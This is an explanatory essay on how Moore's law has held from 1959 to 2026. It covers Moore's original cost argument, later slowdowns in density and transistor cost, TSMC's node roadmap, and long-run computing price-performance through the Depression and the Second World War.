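# How robust has Moore's law been? Its record since 1959 and the conditions that supported it

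## What Moore's law says and why its long run is disputed

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor in California and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965 and gave the interval as one year. In 1975 he lengthened it to two years, the figure most people now quote. The law describes what engineers in one industry have achieved and is not a law of nature, but the trend has lasted so long that companies and governments plan around it. Whether it would continue in worse conditions depends on what has kept it going.

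A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and computers use very large numbers of them to calculate and store data. Until the 1960s, manufacturers mostly built circuits by wiring separate transistors, resistors and other parts together on a board. An integrated circuit, or chip, has the parts and their connections on one piece of silicon. Chipmakers produce many chips at once on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon. They print the circuit patterns on it with light, a process called lithography, and then cut the wafer into dies, one for each chip. Flaws ruin some dies, and the share that work is called the yield.

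### The argument of 1965

Moore made his forecast to win over doubtful customers. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that an integrated circuit then cost significantly more than the same circuit built from separate parts, and that the military was the main user. His article for the trade magazine *Electronics* began as an internal Fairchild document, which Laws (2015) describes in *Moore's Law@50* as an effort to get the company's customers to design the newest technology into their computers.

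Customers also worried about yield, the share of chips that work. At the time, only 10 to 20 percent of the transistors that chipmakers produced worked. Critics reasoned that if each transistor had a 20 percent chance of working, all eight on a chip would work only about three times in a million. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist, explains why this was wrong in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Defects are spots scattered across the silicon, and one spot can ruin two neighbouring transistors as easily as one. Eight transistors packed closely together therefore fail about as often as a single one.

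Moore (1965) based his argument in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* on cost. If a packaged chip costs C to make, holds N components, and works with probability Y(N), each working component costs C / (N × Y(N)). While N is small, the yield barely changes, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. Past a certain point, each added component lowers the yield by a larger proportion than it raises N, and the cost per component rises. At any given time, therefore, one value of N gives the lowest cost per component.

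Moore put that value at 50 components in 1965, up from about ten in 1962. As manufacturing improved, the whole cost curve fell, and the number of components at its lowest point roughly doubled each year. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. The 1975 figure comes from the line on his graph, which was based on five data points, the first of them a single transistor in 1959 rather than a chip. Sixteen annual doublings from one give 65,536.

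He also checked that the forecast required no exotic technology. At existing manufacturing tolerances, a quarter of a million components would fit on a square inch, so 65,000 would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were already an inch or more across. He saw no fundamental barrier to perfect yields and thought they required only engineering effort. The open question for him was when such a chip would be worth making. Mollick (2006), a management scholar who traced the law's history, stresses that leading researchers of the time assumed the industry could develop any production method it could justify economically.

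### The revision of 1975

By 1975 Intel had a memory chip with about 32,000 components, one doubling short of the forecast. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed the growth since 1959 to three sources. Dies had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines and narrower spaces between them had raised density about 32-fold. Together these account for a 640-fold increase. Annual doubling called for an increase of about 65,000-fold, which left a factor of roughly 100 for what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness". By this he meant that engineers had removed wasted space by shrinking or dropping the structures that isolate components from one another and by packing the components themselves more tightly.

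The 1975 chip was a charge-coupled device, a memory that passes packets of electric charge along a row of closely spaced electrodes. Its active areas already sat side by side, which left little room for improvement through better design. Moore thought better design could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

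The two-year figure is rounded. Larger dies and finer lines had accounted for a little over nine of the sixteen doublings, or about one every 21 months. Two decades later, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) conceded that the two factors had contributed closer to 60 percent of the progress than half, but that he had not trusted his data enough at the time to press the difference. He also misjudged when the slowdown would begin. He expected the annual doubling to continue for five more years because Intel was developing larger charge-coupled memories. But alpha particles (a form of radiation) from the packaging material erased bits in these memories, so Intel dropped the line and the slowdown began immediately.

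So the trend that people describe as unbroken slowed by half in its sixteenth year, and the law survived because Moore restated it. Mollick goes further, treating Moore's law as a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. He argues that these revisions make it look like a single accurate prediction. This matters for any claim that the law is robust, because a forecast will rarely be wrong for long if its rate or the quantity it predicts can be changed.

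### Four quantities under one name

The quantity that Moore's law describes has changed too. Moore complained in 1995 that the term had come to cover almost anything about semiconductors that makes a straight line on semi-log paper, on which steady percentage growth looks straight. Four of these quantities matter for judging the record, and they can change at different rates.

Moore's original measure was the number of components per chip. Strictly, his 1965 figure was the number at which each component cost least, while most later graphs show the largest chips on sale. Moore thought the difference was small, because costs rise so steeply past the cheapest point that nobody would go far beyond it. He also counted resistors, diodes and capacitors, whereas later versions often count only transistors, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out. The count changed because the circuits that became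 dominant relied much less on other parts than early chips, many of which held more resistors than transistors.

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre. A chipmaker can add components without raising density by making the die larger, or raise density without adding components by making the same chip smaller. Mack thinks the industry mostly added components with larger dies in its early days and mostly shrank chips in recent decades, because chips in cars, toys and household appliances did not need ever more transistors. The names of nodes, the successive generations of manufacturing technology, reflected this change. In the 1980s firms named a node after the capacity of its memory chips, but by the early 1990s they had begun to name it after the size of the features it could print.

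Cost per transistor has fallen furthest. In 1995 a buyer could get a memory chip with more than four million transistors for less than Fairchild's first planar transistor had cost in 1960. Moore put the fall at roughly ten-million-fold. Cost per transistor falls in step with rising density only while the price of a given area of finished silicon stays about the same. It did so for decades, at roughly a billion dollars an acre by Moore's estimate. Mack estimated in 2015 that the manufacturing cost of that area had risen about 10 percent a year over the previous decade, while the area of a transistor had shrunk about 25 percent a year. On those figures, a transistor still got 17 or 18 percent cheaper each year. If silicon costs had risen by a third each year, transistors would not have become cheaper, even with the same growth in density.

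In September 2022 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said it was alive and well. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* attributes such disagreements partly to loose use of the term, especially the neglect of cost. Both men also had products to sell, so neither statement is strong evidence.

Price-performance, the computing work that a unit of money buys, is the broadest of the four. The popular claim that chips double in performance every 18 months belongs here. Moore attributed it to his Intel colleague Dave House, who combined the two-year doubling of transistors with their increasing speed. Moore insisted that he had never said 18 months. House's reasoning relied on a scaling rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, under which smaller transistors were faster and used less power. The rule failed in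 the early 2000s. Transistors below about 100 nanometres leaked current even when switched off, and engineers could no longer keep cutting the voltage. Component counts kept rising after that, but speed no longer rose automatically with them.

Only price-performance supports the common statement that Moore's law has held "since the 1950s". Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built an early integrated circuit in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out in 1959 how to make one from a single piece of silicon. Fairchild announced its first silicon chip, which had four transistors, in 1961. A count of components per chip cannot start before there were chips, and Moore's own line goes back to 1959 only because he used a single transistor as its first point. Computers of the early and middle 1950s ran on vacuum tubes and separate transistors. They too gave more calculation for the money over time,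 but without integrated circuits. Evidence from those years or earlier can show that progress in computing is older than the chip, but it cannot extend the record of Moore's law as Moore defined it.

### How sales pay for the next step

Moore insisted that his law is "really about economics", and he had a loop in mind. A new node makes transistors cheaper, which makes new products worth building and so widens the market. Sales to the wider market pay for research and new fabs (chip factories), which produce the next node. The Chip Letter describes a version of this cycle but cautions that it leaves a good deal out.

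The loop works only if demand is elastic, meaning that total spending rises when the price falls. If the price of a transistor falls tenfold, the industry must sell more than ten times as many to take in more money, and for decades it did. In 1964 Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that in about a decade the industry would be making 750 million logic gates (small circuits of a few transistors each) a year. Moore thought the number huge but later called it a ridiculously large underestimate. By 2005 chipmakers were shipping more than a billion billion transistors a year at an average price of about a hundred billionths of a dollar, and the industry's revenue had grown a hundredfold since Intel's founding in 1968.

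Competition speeds up this cycle. Moore compared chipmakers to sellers of real estate. A firm that stays on an older node fits fewer transistors into the same expensive area, so its products cost more to make and perform worse than those of rivals at the leading edge, the most advanced node in volume production. Moore called this combination "competitively catastrophic". A monopolist could in principle sustain the cycle, since it too would gain from a bigger market, but it would have less reason to hurry.

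The loop can fail if engineers cannot build the next node, customers stop buying more when prices fall, or investors refuse to pay for the next fab. Moore worried about financing well before others took the problem seriously. A typical piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel started, and in 1995 he expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years. Revenue could not keep up for ever, because he calculated that if the industry's growth continued, chips would make up all of world output by the middle of the twenty-first century. He concluded that finance would increasingly set the pace of technical progress.

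The loop also does not explain how it began. In the early 1960s chips were too expensive for most commercial buyers, so there was no wide market whose sales could pay for the next improvement. According to Mack, the only real customers were NASA and the American military, which bought chips before they were worth the price to anyone else.

### The target that firms believed in

Carver Mead, the Caltech professor who named Moore's law, attributes its record partly to people's expectations. He told Courtland in *Q&A*, an interview for IEEE Spectrum, that such progress takes enormous effort from many clever people, who will not make the effort unless they think it will succeed. Moore came to agree, and called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" in a remark that appears in Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine. The historian Cyrus Mody, in *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, borrows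 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's description of economics as "an engine, not a camera" to argue that the curve helps to produce the behaviour it appears only to record.

Moore gave the best evidence for this in 2006. The industry had been introducing a new node about every three years, at first without analysing the pace. Once firms saw the pattern, they tried to keep to it, and an industry roadmap eventually made it a formal goal. Because everybody then knew when the next node was due, firms began introducing nodes every two years to get ahead of their rivals. Craig Barrett, a former chief executive of Intel, said in 2002 that everybody at the company accepted the law as a "fundamental expectation".

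The evidence that belief in the trend sustained it is limited, because the witnesses are mostly insiders and some of what they describe would have happened through ordinary rivalry anyway. Belief also cannot explain the growth from 1959 to 1965, which came before Moore had drawn his line. His own confident expectation of five more years of annual doubling, backed by products in development, collapsed in 1975 because of a few stray particles. Mead does not claim that belief is enough. When Courtland suggested to him that physics also had to allow the trend, he replied that this was why it had been important to work out the physical limits. He and his student Bruce Hoeneisen gave engineers sound reason to believe in the trend with work first presented in 1968, which concluded that transistors could shrink to about 150 nanometres, roughly a hundredth of the size that anyone had thought possible.

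On his site The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks whether curves like Moore's law fulfil themselves or reveal a tendency in technology itself. He cites an older curve that pointed to spaceflight decades before enthusiasts expected it. The answer affects how the trend would respond to a major disruption. If the tendency lies in the technology, a disaster in one country should do little more than delay progress. If the trend depends on thousands of suppliers and customers expecting the next node on time, a disaster that interrupted progress for long enough could destroy that expectation as well as the factories, though a shared target might equally help the surviving companies resume.

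### The dispute

The long run of Moore's law can therefore be read as a sign that the trend is hard to stop or as a product of unusually favorable conditions. It has outlasted every forecast of its end for about six decades, and Mody notes in *Moore's Regula* that it held far longer than Moore or anyone else expected. The number of components kept rising even as engineers replaced materials, tools and kinds of circuit, and whole firms dropped out. But over the same period, governments bought the first chips, the main chipmaking countries stayed largely free of war on their own soil, trade in chips and chipmaking tools was mostly open, and private buyers spent more in almost every decade. Mack, who has spent much of his career expecting the law to end, holds that nothing about it was inevitable. On that view, the record shows what the industry could do under those conditions, and how it would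 perform without them is not yet known.

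## How well the law has held, 1959 to 2026

*What is Moore's Law?* (Our World in Data, 2023) concludes that the number of transistors on leading chips has doubled about every two years for more than half a century. On a logarithmic chart, the count has followed a nearly straight line since the early 1970s. However, the count combines the effects of bigger chips and smaller transistors, and it leaves out chips' cost and speed. Chip size, transistor size, cost and speed have each changed at their own pace, and most of these trends had slowed well before 2026.

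### Components per chip

Component counts grew fastest in the first decade after Moore's 1965 forecast. He predicted ten doublings by 1975, and Intel's charge-coupled memory reached about nine, or one every 13 months. That memory was an unusually favourable case, and processors of the time were much simpler. The Intel 8080 of 1974 had about 6,000 transistors, which is a doubling every 16 or 17 months from the 64 components that Moore's line implied for 1965.

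The two-year pace that followed was very regular. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,250 transistors, and its 486 of 1989 had 1.18 million, which is nine doublings in 18 years. The first Core i7, in 2008, had 731 million, a little over nine more doublings in 19 years.

The sources of that growth changed over time. The 486 was about 14 times as large as the 4004, so its transistor density was only 36 times as high, which means density doubled every three and a half years. The Core i7 was only 50% larger than the 486, and density doubled about every 2.2 years between the two. Dies had almost stopped growing, but engineers were shrinking transistors faster, so the transistor count kept growing at its old pace.

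The timing of new nodes explains much of this. Each node shrank the smallest printable feature by about 30 percent, which roughly halved a transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and doubled density. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) found that new nodes arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s and about every two years after that. During the three-year period, makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled chip capacity at each node. Memory capacity per chip therefore doubled every 18 months, the figure Moore denied having given for his law.

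Flamm attributes the change to two-year nodes largely to an industry roadmap that Sematech, an American research consortium, sponsored in the early 1990s. He agrees with the economists Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that the change came in the middle of the decade, although later versions of the roadmap put it in 1998. Intel's record slightly exaggerates the acceleration, because the company moved to a two-year cycle partly to catch up with the DRAM makers. In 1991 it was three years behind them in adopting the newest node, and it caught up in 1997.

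### How fast chips got cheaper

The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon multiplied by the transistor's area. If the cost per area stays flat and each node halves the transistor's area, the cost of a transistor falls 21 percent a year with a new node every three years and 29 percent a year with one every two years. Processing became more expensive at each node, but chipmakers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per area back down. The last such move, to 300-millimetre wafers, came around 2002. In 2005 Intel expected to use 450-millimetre wafers at its 22 nm node, but it reached that node in 2012 without them.

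Prices often fell faster than this arithmetic implies, because designers also found ways to pack circuits more tightly and because newer chips ran faster. Flamm's index of DRAM prices fell by about 45 percent a year between 1974 and 1985. The decline slowed to 25 percent a year in the late 1980s and 17 percent in the early 1990s, when trade disputes over Asian memory chips affected prices worldwide, and then sped up to 46 percent between 1995 and 1999. The US government's index of microprocessor prices fell by about half every year from 1995 to 2004.

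These rapid price declines overstate how much faster the technology was improving. Prices include the seller's profit margin, and margins shrank in the late 1990s because Intel faced stronger competition from AMD and memory makers had built too much capacity. Price declines then slowed after 2001, even though new nodes still arrived every two years. The rate of price decline can therefore change for several years without a matching change in the pace of engineering.

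### Why chips stopped getting much faster

Dennard's scaling rule explains why each new node made chips faster as well as denser until the early 2000s. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30 percent and cut its voltage by the same proportion, it stores about 30 percent less charge per volt. The energy of each switch is proportional to that capacity times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent of its old value. The transistor can also switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power is the energy per switch times the number of switches per second, so it falls by about half. Since the transistor also takes up half the area, each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. A chipmaker could therefore double the number of transistors and run them 40 percent faster without better cooling.

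The rule requires the voltage to fall at every node, but by the early 2000s the voltage could no longer keep falling. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage. To keep it fast on a lower supply, engineers must lower the threshold as well, and each cut of 60 to 100 millivolts makes the transistor leak about ten times as much current when it is off. If the voltage stays the same while the transistor shrinks and speeds up as before, its power does not fall, so twice as many transistors in the same area give off twice the heat.

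Clock rates, the number of steps a processor takes each second, stalled in 2003 and 2004, and for years afterwards Intel's fastest chips ran at no more than 4 gigahertz. Flamm's comparison of Intel desktop processors on SPEC, a standard set of test programs, shows the effect. Performance on everyday programs rose by 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, doubling every 18 months. It rose by about a third a year until 2004, and by 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, a doubling time of nearly four and a half years. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years throughout.

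Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. More cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a twentieth of a program must run in sequence, 16 cores finish it about nine times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can finish it more than 20 times as fast. Heat also limits how many cores can run at once. Researchers whom Flamm cites projected that by 2018 up to half of a chip might have to be switched off at any moment, a problem they called dark silicon.

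### Intel falls behind schedule

The two-year cycle of nodes continued for about a decade after Dennard scaling ended. Intel planned its products around the cycle in a scheme it called tick-tock, with a new node one year and a new processor design on the same node the next. It reached 22 nm in 2012. The 14 nm node came late, in 2014, after Intel struggled with defects. The old schedule would have brought 10 nm in 2016, but Intel postponed it until late 2019 at the earliest, about five years after 14 nm. The company acknowledged the end of tick-tock in 2016.

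Flamm concludes that the two-year cycle ended for good in 2014. His evidence is strongest for Intel, which had long been the most prominent firm at the leading edge. By early 2017 TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, was making chips for Apple in volume on a node that it also called 10 nm. Many in the industry thought this process was only about half a node ahead of Intel's 14 nm, less than the name implied. But TSMC went on to take the lead from Intel, so Intel's failure slowed the trend but did not stop it.

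Forecasts that the trend would end completely have a poor record. In 2016 Bill Holt, who ran manufacturing at Intel, expected that chipmakers would have to introduce an unfamiliar kind of device within four or five years, probably alongside ordinary silicon transistors. Ten years later the most advanced chips still rely on silicon, but the shape of their transistors has changed. In the newest nodes, the gate that switches the current wraps around thin horizontal sheets of silicon, which reduces leakage.

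### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Around 2012, companies that design chips but do not make them, including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, began to complain publicly that the cost of their transistors was falling more slowly with each new node or had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation and waited five years, from 2011 to 2016, to move their graphics processors to a new node. In 2015 a marketing director at Samsung's contract chipmaking business said that cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising.

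Intel told its investors the opposite. By its figures, processing each square millimetre cost about two and a half times as much in 2014 as in 2002, but a transistor took up only about 4 percent of its 2002 area. Cost per transistor had therefore fallen by 89 percent, most steeply at 14 nm. Flamm doubts that these figures are real averages. They show transistor area shrinking by exactly the same proportion for five nodes in a row, which looks more like a trend line than factory data.

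Part of the disagreement comes from which costs each side counted. A chipmaker's processing cost leaves out what the customer spends on designing the chip and on masks, the patterned plates through which lithography machines print circuits. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million at the 90 nm node in 2004 and $270 million at 16 or 14 nm in 2014. The later sum comes to $1.35 a chip for a customer that sells 200 million chips and $27 a chip for one that sells ten million. The same node can therefore lower the cost per transistor for a phone maker and raise it for a smaller firm.

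Economists have had a similar dispute over prices. The government's microprocessor index fell by only about 3 percent a year between 2011 and 2015. David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, whose work is summarized in the World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015), argue that the official method, which follows the price of the same chip over time, was misleading. If Intel keeps an old chip at $300 and releases one that is 25 percent faster for the same price, the index does not move, although buyers can now get 25 percent more performance for the money. According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, after 2006 Intel began to hold its prices roughly steady over a chip's life. Byrne and his colleagues measured performance directly and found that quality-adjusted prices had kept falling rapidly.

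Flamm reaches a different result with a regression that separates the effect of a chip's features, such as clock rate, cores, memory and power use, from the effect of time. He ran it on Intel's price lists for 162 pairs of neighbouring months between 1996 and 2014. From 2010 to 2014, quality-adjusted prices fell by only low single-digit percentages a year. He thinks the rival estimate most likely leaves out features that affect cost. To show how much this can matter, he simulated a market in which quality-adjusted prices fell by exactly $10. A regression using speed alone gave a fall of $75.

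Flamm chose the numbers in the simulation, so it shows that such a bias is possible but gives little evidence of its size in Intel's real prices. His case is stronger because price declines slowed for other products too. The price of the finished wafers that contract chipmakers sell fell by 16 percent in 2005 and by 8 percent in 2010. Korean export prices for DRAM were roughly flat from 2011 to 2016, after falling 38 percent a year over the previous seven years. But by 2011 three firms sold 80 to 90 percent of the world's DRAM, and they may have kept more of the savings instead of lowering prices. The slowdown in price declines is well established, but its cause is less certain. These figures all predate the AI chip boom of the 2020s.

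### TSMC's nodes in 2026

By 2026 TSMC's published plans gave the clearest view of the leading edge. TSMC says its newest node in volume production, N2, reached that stage in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC (2025) announced the next full node, A14, for 2028. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that trial production would begin in 2027. These node names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor, although they suggest 2 and 1.4 nanometres.

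TSMC states the density of each node relative to an older one. For most chips it gives separate figures for logic (the circuits that calculate) and for a typical mixture of circuits. The figures in the table come from TSMC (2026), from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) and, for N2, from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. N3E is a version of the earlier 3 nm node, and N2P is an improved N2.

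| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Gain in logic density | Gain for a mixed chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | late 2025 | N3E | up to 20% | 15% |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | no figure | 7–10% |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 2–3% | no figure |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 23% | 20% |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 6% | no figure |

TSMC now brings out smaller steps more often, so gains per node are hard to compare with past ones unless they are converted to doubling times. If density grows by a fraction g over t years and keeps growing at that rate, it doubles in t × ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. N2 in late 2025 and A14 in the second half of 2028 are about 2.7 years apart, and ln 2 / ln 1.23 is about 3.35, so logic density would double in roughly nine years. The figure would be about seven years if A14 came at the very start of 2028, and about ten and a half if it came at the end of that year. Including A13, due a year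 after A14, lengthens the nine years to nearly ten. At the old two-year pace, A14 would be about two and a half times as dense as N2.

N2 was no better. TSMC claims it is 15 to 20 percent denser than N3E, which came about two years earlier, and that pace means a doubling time of between seven and a half and ten years. TSMC often puts "up to" in front of such claims, and finished chips may well fall short of them. Since the company has an incentive to make its nodes look good, such small gains are strong evidence that density growth has slowed.

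Most of the gains at A16 come from moving the power wires to the back of the silicon, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires. TSMC had planned volume production for 2026 and now expects it in 2027. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, told Tom's Hardware that the process would be ready in 2026 and that the date of volume production depended on customers.

SRAM, the fast memory on processor chips, has limited gains in density. It stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. These cells became hard to shrink because designers had already packed them about as tightly as they could, and very small transistors vary so much that a cell can lose its bit. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell took up about 0.021 square micrometres at its 5 nm node in 2020 and the same area at N3E, a later 3 nm node. Logic could still shrink, so memory took up a larger share of a chip when the same design moved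 to a newer node.

There are signs of a modest recovery. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's mixed chip is half logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, which handle continuous signals. If these are shares of the area on the older node, and the memory and analog parts shrink equally, the published gains imply that those parts became about 10 percent denser at N2 and will become roughly 17 percent denser at A14. Because TSMC rounds its ratios, the A14 figure could be off by as much as ten points in either direction.

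TSMC's announcements of A14 and A13 give figures for speed, power and density but not cost. A density gain of 23 percent lowers the cost of a logic transistor only if a finished wafer costs less than 23 percent more. Intel's figures show that transistor area shrank by 38 percent at each node from 2002 to 2012, so the company could absorb much larger increases in processing cost and still sell cheaper transistors. TSMC has little room for such increases today, and public figures do not show whether its costs stay within that limit.

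### More silicon in each package

Chipmakers have kept transistor counts rising by putting more silicon into each product. A lithography machine can print only about 850 square millimetres in one exposure, an area called the reticle limit. To exceed it, manufacturers connect several dies on a shared base and sell the package as one processor.

Intel's Xeon Phi of 2012 had five billion transistors on a single very large die. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor of 2026, has 336 billion on two dies at the reticle limit and two smaller ones. The count doubled about every 2.3 years per package and about every 2.8 years per large die. Both rates are far faster than the doubling every nine years that TSMC's plans imply, but Rubin uses a version of the 3 nm node, so the weaker gains of N2 and A14 have not yet reached such processors.

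Package area is growing faster than transistor density. TSMC now makes a base with 5.5 times the area of the reticle limit and plans one of 14 times for 2028, which would double the area about every 18 months. The larger base would carry about ten large computing dies and 20 stacks of memory chips. Larger dies also supplied part of the increase that Moore described in 1975. But larger packages do little to support his argument about cost, because a second die costs about as much as the first and joining them costs extra.

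Price-performance has also improved faster than density. If Intel held its prices steady after 2006 while performance rose by 17 to 25 percent a year, the computing a dollar bought doubled every three to four and a half years. That is much slower than in the late 1990s but faster than TSMC's planned rate for density. Power use matters too, because electricity is a large part of the cost of running a processor. TSMC says A14 will use 25 to 30 percent less power than N2 at the same speed. Designers of AI chips also get more work from each transistor by building circuits for a few kinds of arithmetic and by using shorter, less precise numbers.

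These differences explain how Huang could call Moore's law dead in 2022 while Gelsinger called it alive. Gelsinger's claim is easiest to defend for transistors per package, which have come close to doubling every two years. Huang's is easiest to defend for density, and for cost to a firm that buys its wafers from others. The annual doubling of Moore's 1965 version has not held since 1975. The growth of packages depends more directly on spending than the shrinking of transistors did, since customers must pay for each added die.

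## Computing through the Depression and the Second World War

The slowdown in density and prices came in peacetime, while the world was spending more on chips, so it is weak evidence of how the trend would hold up in a war or a slump. The record for price-performance is much longer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Steve Jurvetson use it to argue that computing improved smoothly through the Great Depression and both world wars. If they are right, the broadest version of Moore's law has held through conditions far worse than any chipmaker has faced.

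### The Kurzweil-Jurvetson chart

Jurvetson posted his version of Kurzweil's chart in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) and has since added newer machines. The chart plots the calculations per second that $1,000 buys after inflation, on a logarithmic scale. The machines run from mechanical calculators through vacuum-tube computers to AI chips, and computing per dollar rises by a factor of ten billion billion over about 120 years. Jurvetson concludes that the Depression, the world wars and recessions affected the fortunes of the companies that built the machines but made no meaningful difference to the long-term path. Kurzweil (2006) described such trends as "very smooth".

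Computing power grew smoothly but not at a constant rate. Yee, in *Progress in Computational Power*, redrew the data from Kurzweil's 1999 book and could not fit a straight line to them, because the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself increases.

The choice of machines also makes the curve look more regular. Jurvetson explains that each point is the best value of its day and that thousands of lesser machines lie below the line. A series of records cannot fall, so ten years without progress would appear only as a gap, and a reader would naturally draw a line across it. Kurzweil's source notes, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, list online chronologies of computer history, a magazine article and a history of the US Army's computers. Such chronologies collect famous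 machines, which may not be the ones that offices and laboratories bought. One of the earliest points, near 1898, is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and never built, so its price and speed are guesses.

There were also few machines to compare. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) found 32 calculating technologies from before 1940 in historical sources, but considered the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12, or little more than one per decade from 1850 to 1940. A chart with so few early points could easily miss a pause of several years in the 1930s.

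### Nordhaus's test

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected data on 253 devices and compared the speed of each with that of a person working by hand. One unit of his scale is roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated early machines by how fast they added, and counted multiplication as repeated addition if a machine could not multiply. For computers from the 1940s to the 1970s, he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with features such as memory. For later ones, he used standard test programs.

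Errors could build up when he joined these measures end to end, so he checked the result directly. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. The computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person on those tasks, compared with 410 billion times in the index.

To calculate the cost of computing, Nordhaus assumed 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 machine then costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour. He added operating costs, divided the total by the machine's speed, and adjusted for inflation.

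He estimated that the cost of computing fell by about 0.6 percent a year before 1945, with a margin of error so wide that he could not rule out no progress at all. In the following decade it fell by about 36 percent a year (a logarithmic rate of 45 percent), halving every 18 months. A statistical search gave 1944 as the most likely date of the change in rate, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 was about 18 times as fast as a person, that of the 1940s about 1,700 times, and that of the 1950s more than 100,000 times.

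Two speed comparisons show how little the mechanical era had achieved. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine was six times as fast as the same clerk with pen and paper. In Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion competed against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. The champion took an average of 75 seconds to add a column of 50 numbers, compared with 120 for the American, and won four of the five contests.

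Nordhaus warns that his figures for the years before 1945 may contain large errors, and that estimates of the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. Errors of that size are too small to explain the break in the mid-1940s, when the annual rate changed by more than forty percentage points. Over ninety years, a factor of three changes the annual rate by little more than one point.

The roboticist Hans Moravec poses a bigger challenge. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) estimated that machines became a thousand times faster than hand calculation between 1900 and 1940, where Nordhaus found a factor of perhaps ten. The gap probably depends on which machine represents 1940. Engineers were then building the first computers from relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Ending the series with a fast relay machine would raise the whole prewar growth rate. But even Moravec's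 figures show an acceleration, from a doubling every four years between 1900 and 1940 to a doubling every two years between 1940 and 1980, over which he gives a millionfold gain.

Kurzweil's double exponential, which starts slowly and speeds up, would fit a slow 1930s and a fast 1950s, but it does not fit the decades that followed. In Nordhaus's series, the logarithmic rate of decline dropped from 45 percent just after the war to 22 percent between 1975 and 1985, then jumped to 74 percent in the next decade. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

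On Nordhaus's figures, the cost of computing was barely falling before the Depression, so the Depression had almost no trend to interrupt and is not evidence that progress in computing can withstand a slump. His data are also too sparse to distinguish the 1930s from the decades around them. Rapid progress began later, during the Second World War.

### What the war paid for

Calculating machines with moving parts could run only as fast as their wheels turned or their relay contacts closed. A vacuum tube switches a current by controlling a stream of electrons, so it has no moving parts. Engineers knew this before the war, but an electronic computer needed thousands of tubes and a customer who would pay for an unproven machine.

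Governments at war became that customer. The US Army contracted the University of Pennsylvania to develop ENIAC, an electronic computer for calculating the paths of artillery shells, which the university unveiled in 1946. In Britain, engineers of the Post Office, then a government department, built Colossus to help break a German teleprinter cipher, and it was in use in 1944. Neither machine was for sale, so a price-performance figure for either one is the cost of a military project divided by the machine's speed, and doesn't reflect a price available to ordinary buyers.

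Wartime production also supplied parts for postwar computers. A computer with 2,000 tubes that each last 10,000 hours on average loses one about every five hours, so its builders needed reliable tubes as much as fast ones. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* cites the historian George Dyson's account of the computer that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton built after the war. Its engineers chose the 6J6, a tube used in huge numbers in wartime equipment. Willis Ware, who was on the team, did not know what they would have used without it. Mass production had made the 6J6 cheap, and the engineers found that it had also made the tube dependable. Tubes sold at a premium for long life often failed sooner than ordinary ones from large production runs.

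No one can show that electronic computing depended on the war. Nordhaus dates the main elements of the computer revolution to around the time the war began, so some of the ideas were already circulating. Without war spending, electronic computers would probably have arrived some years later, and the mass production of vacuum tubes made them easier to build.

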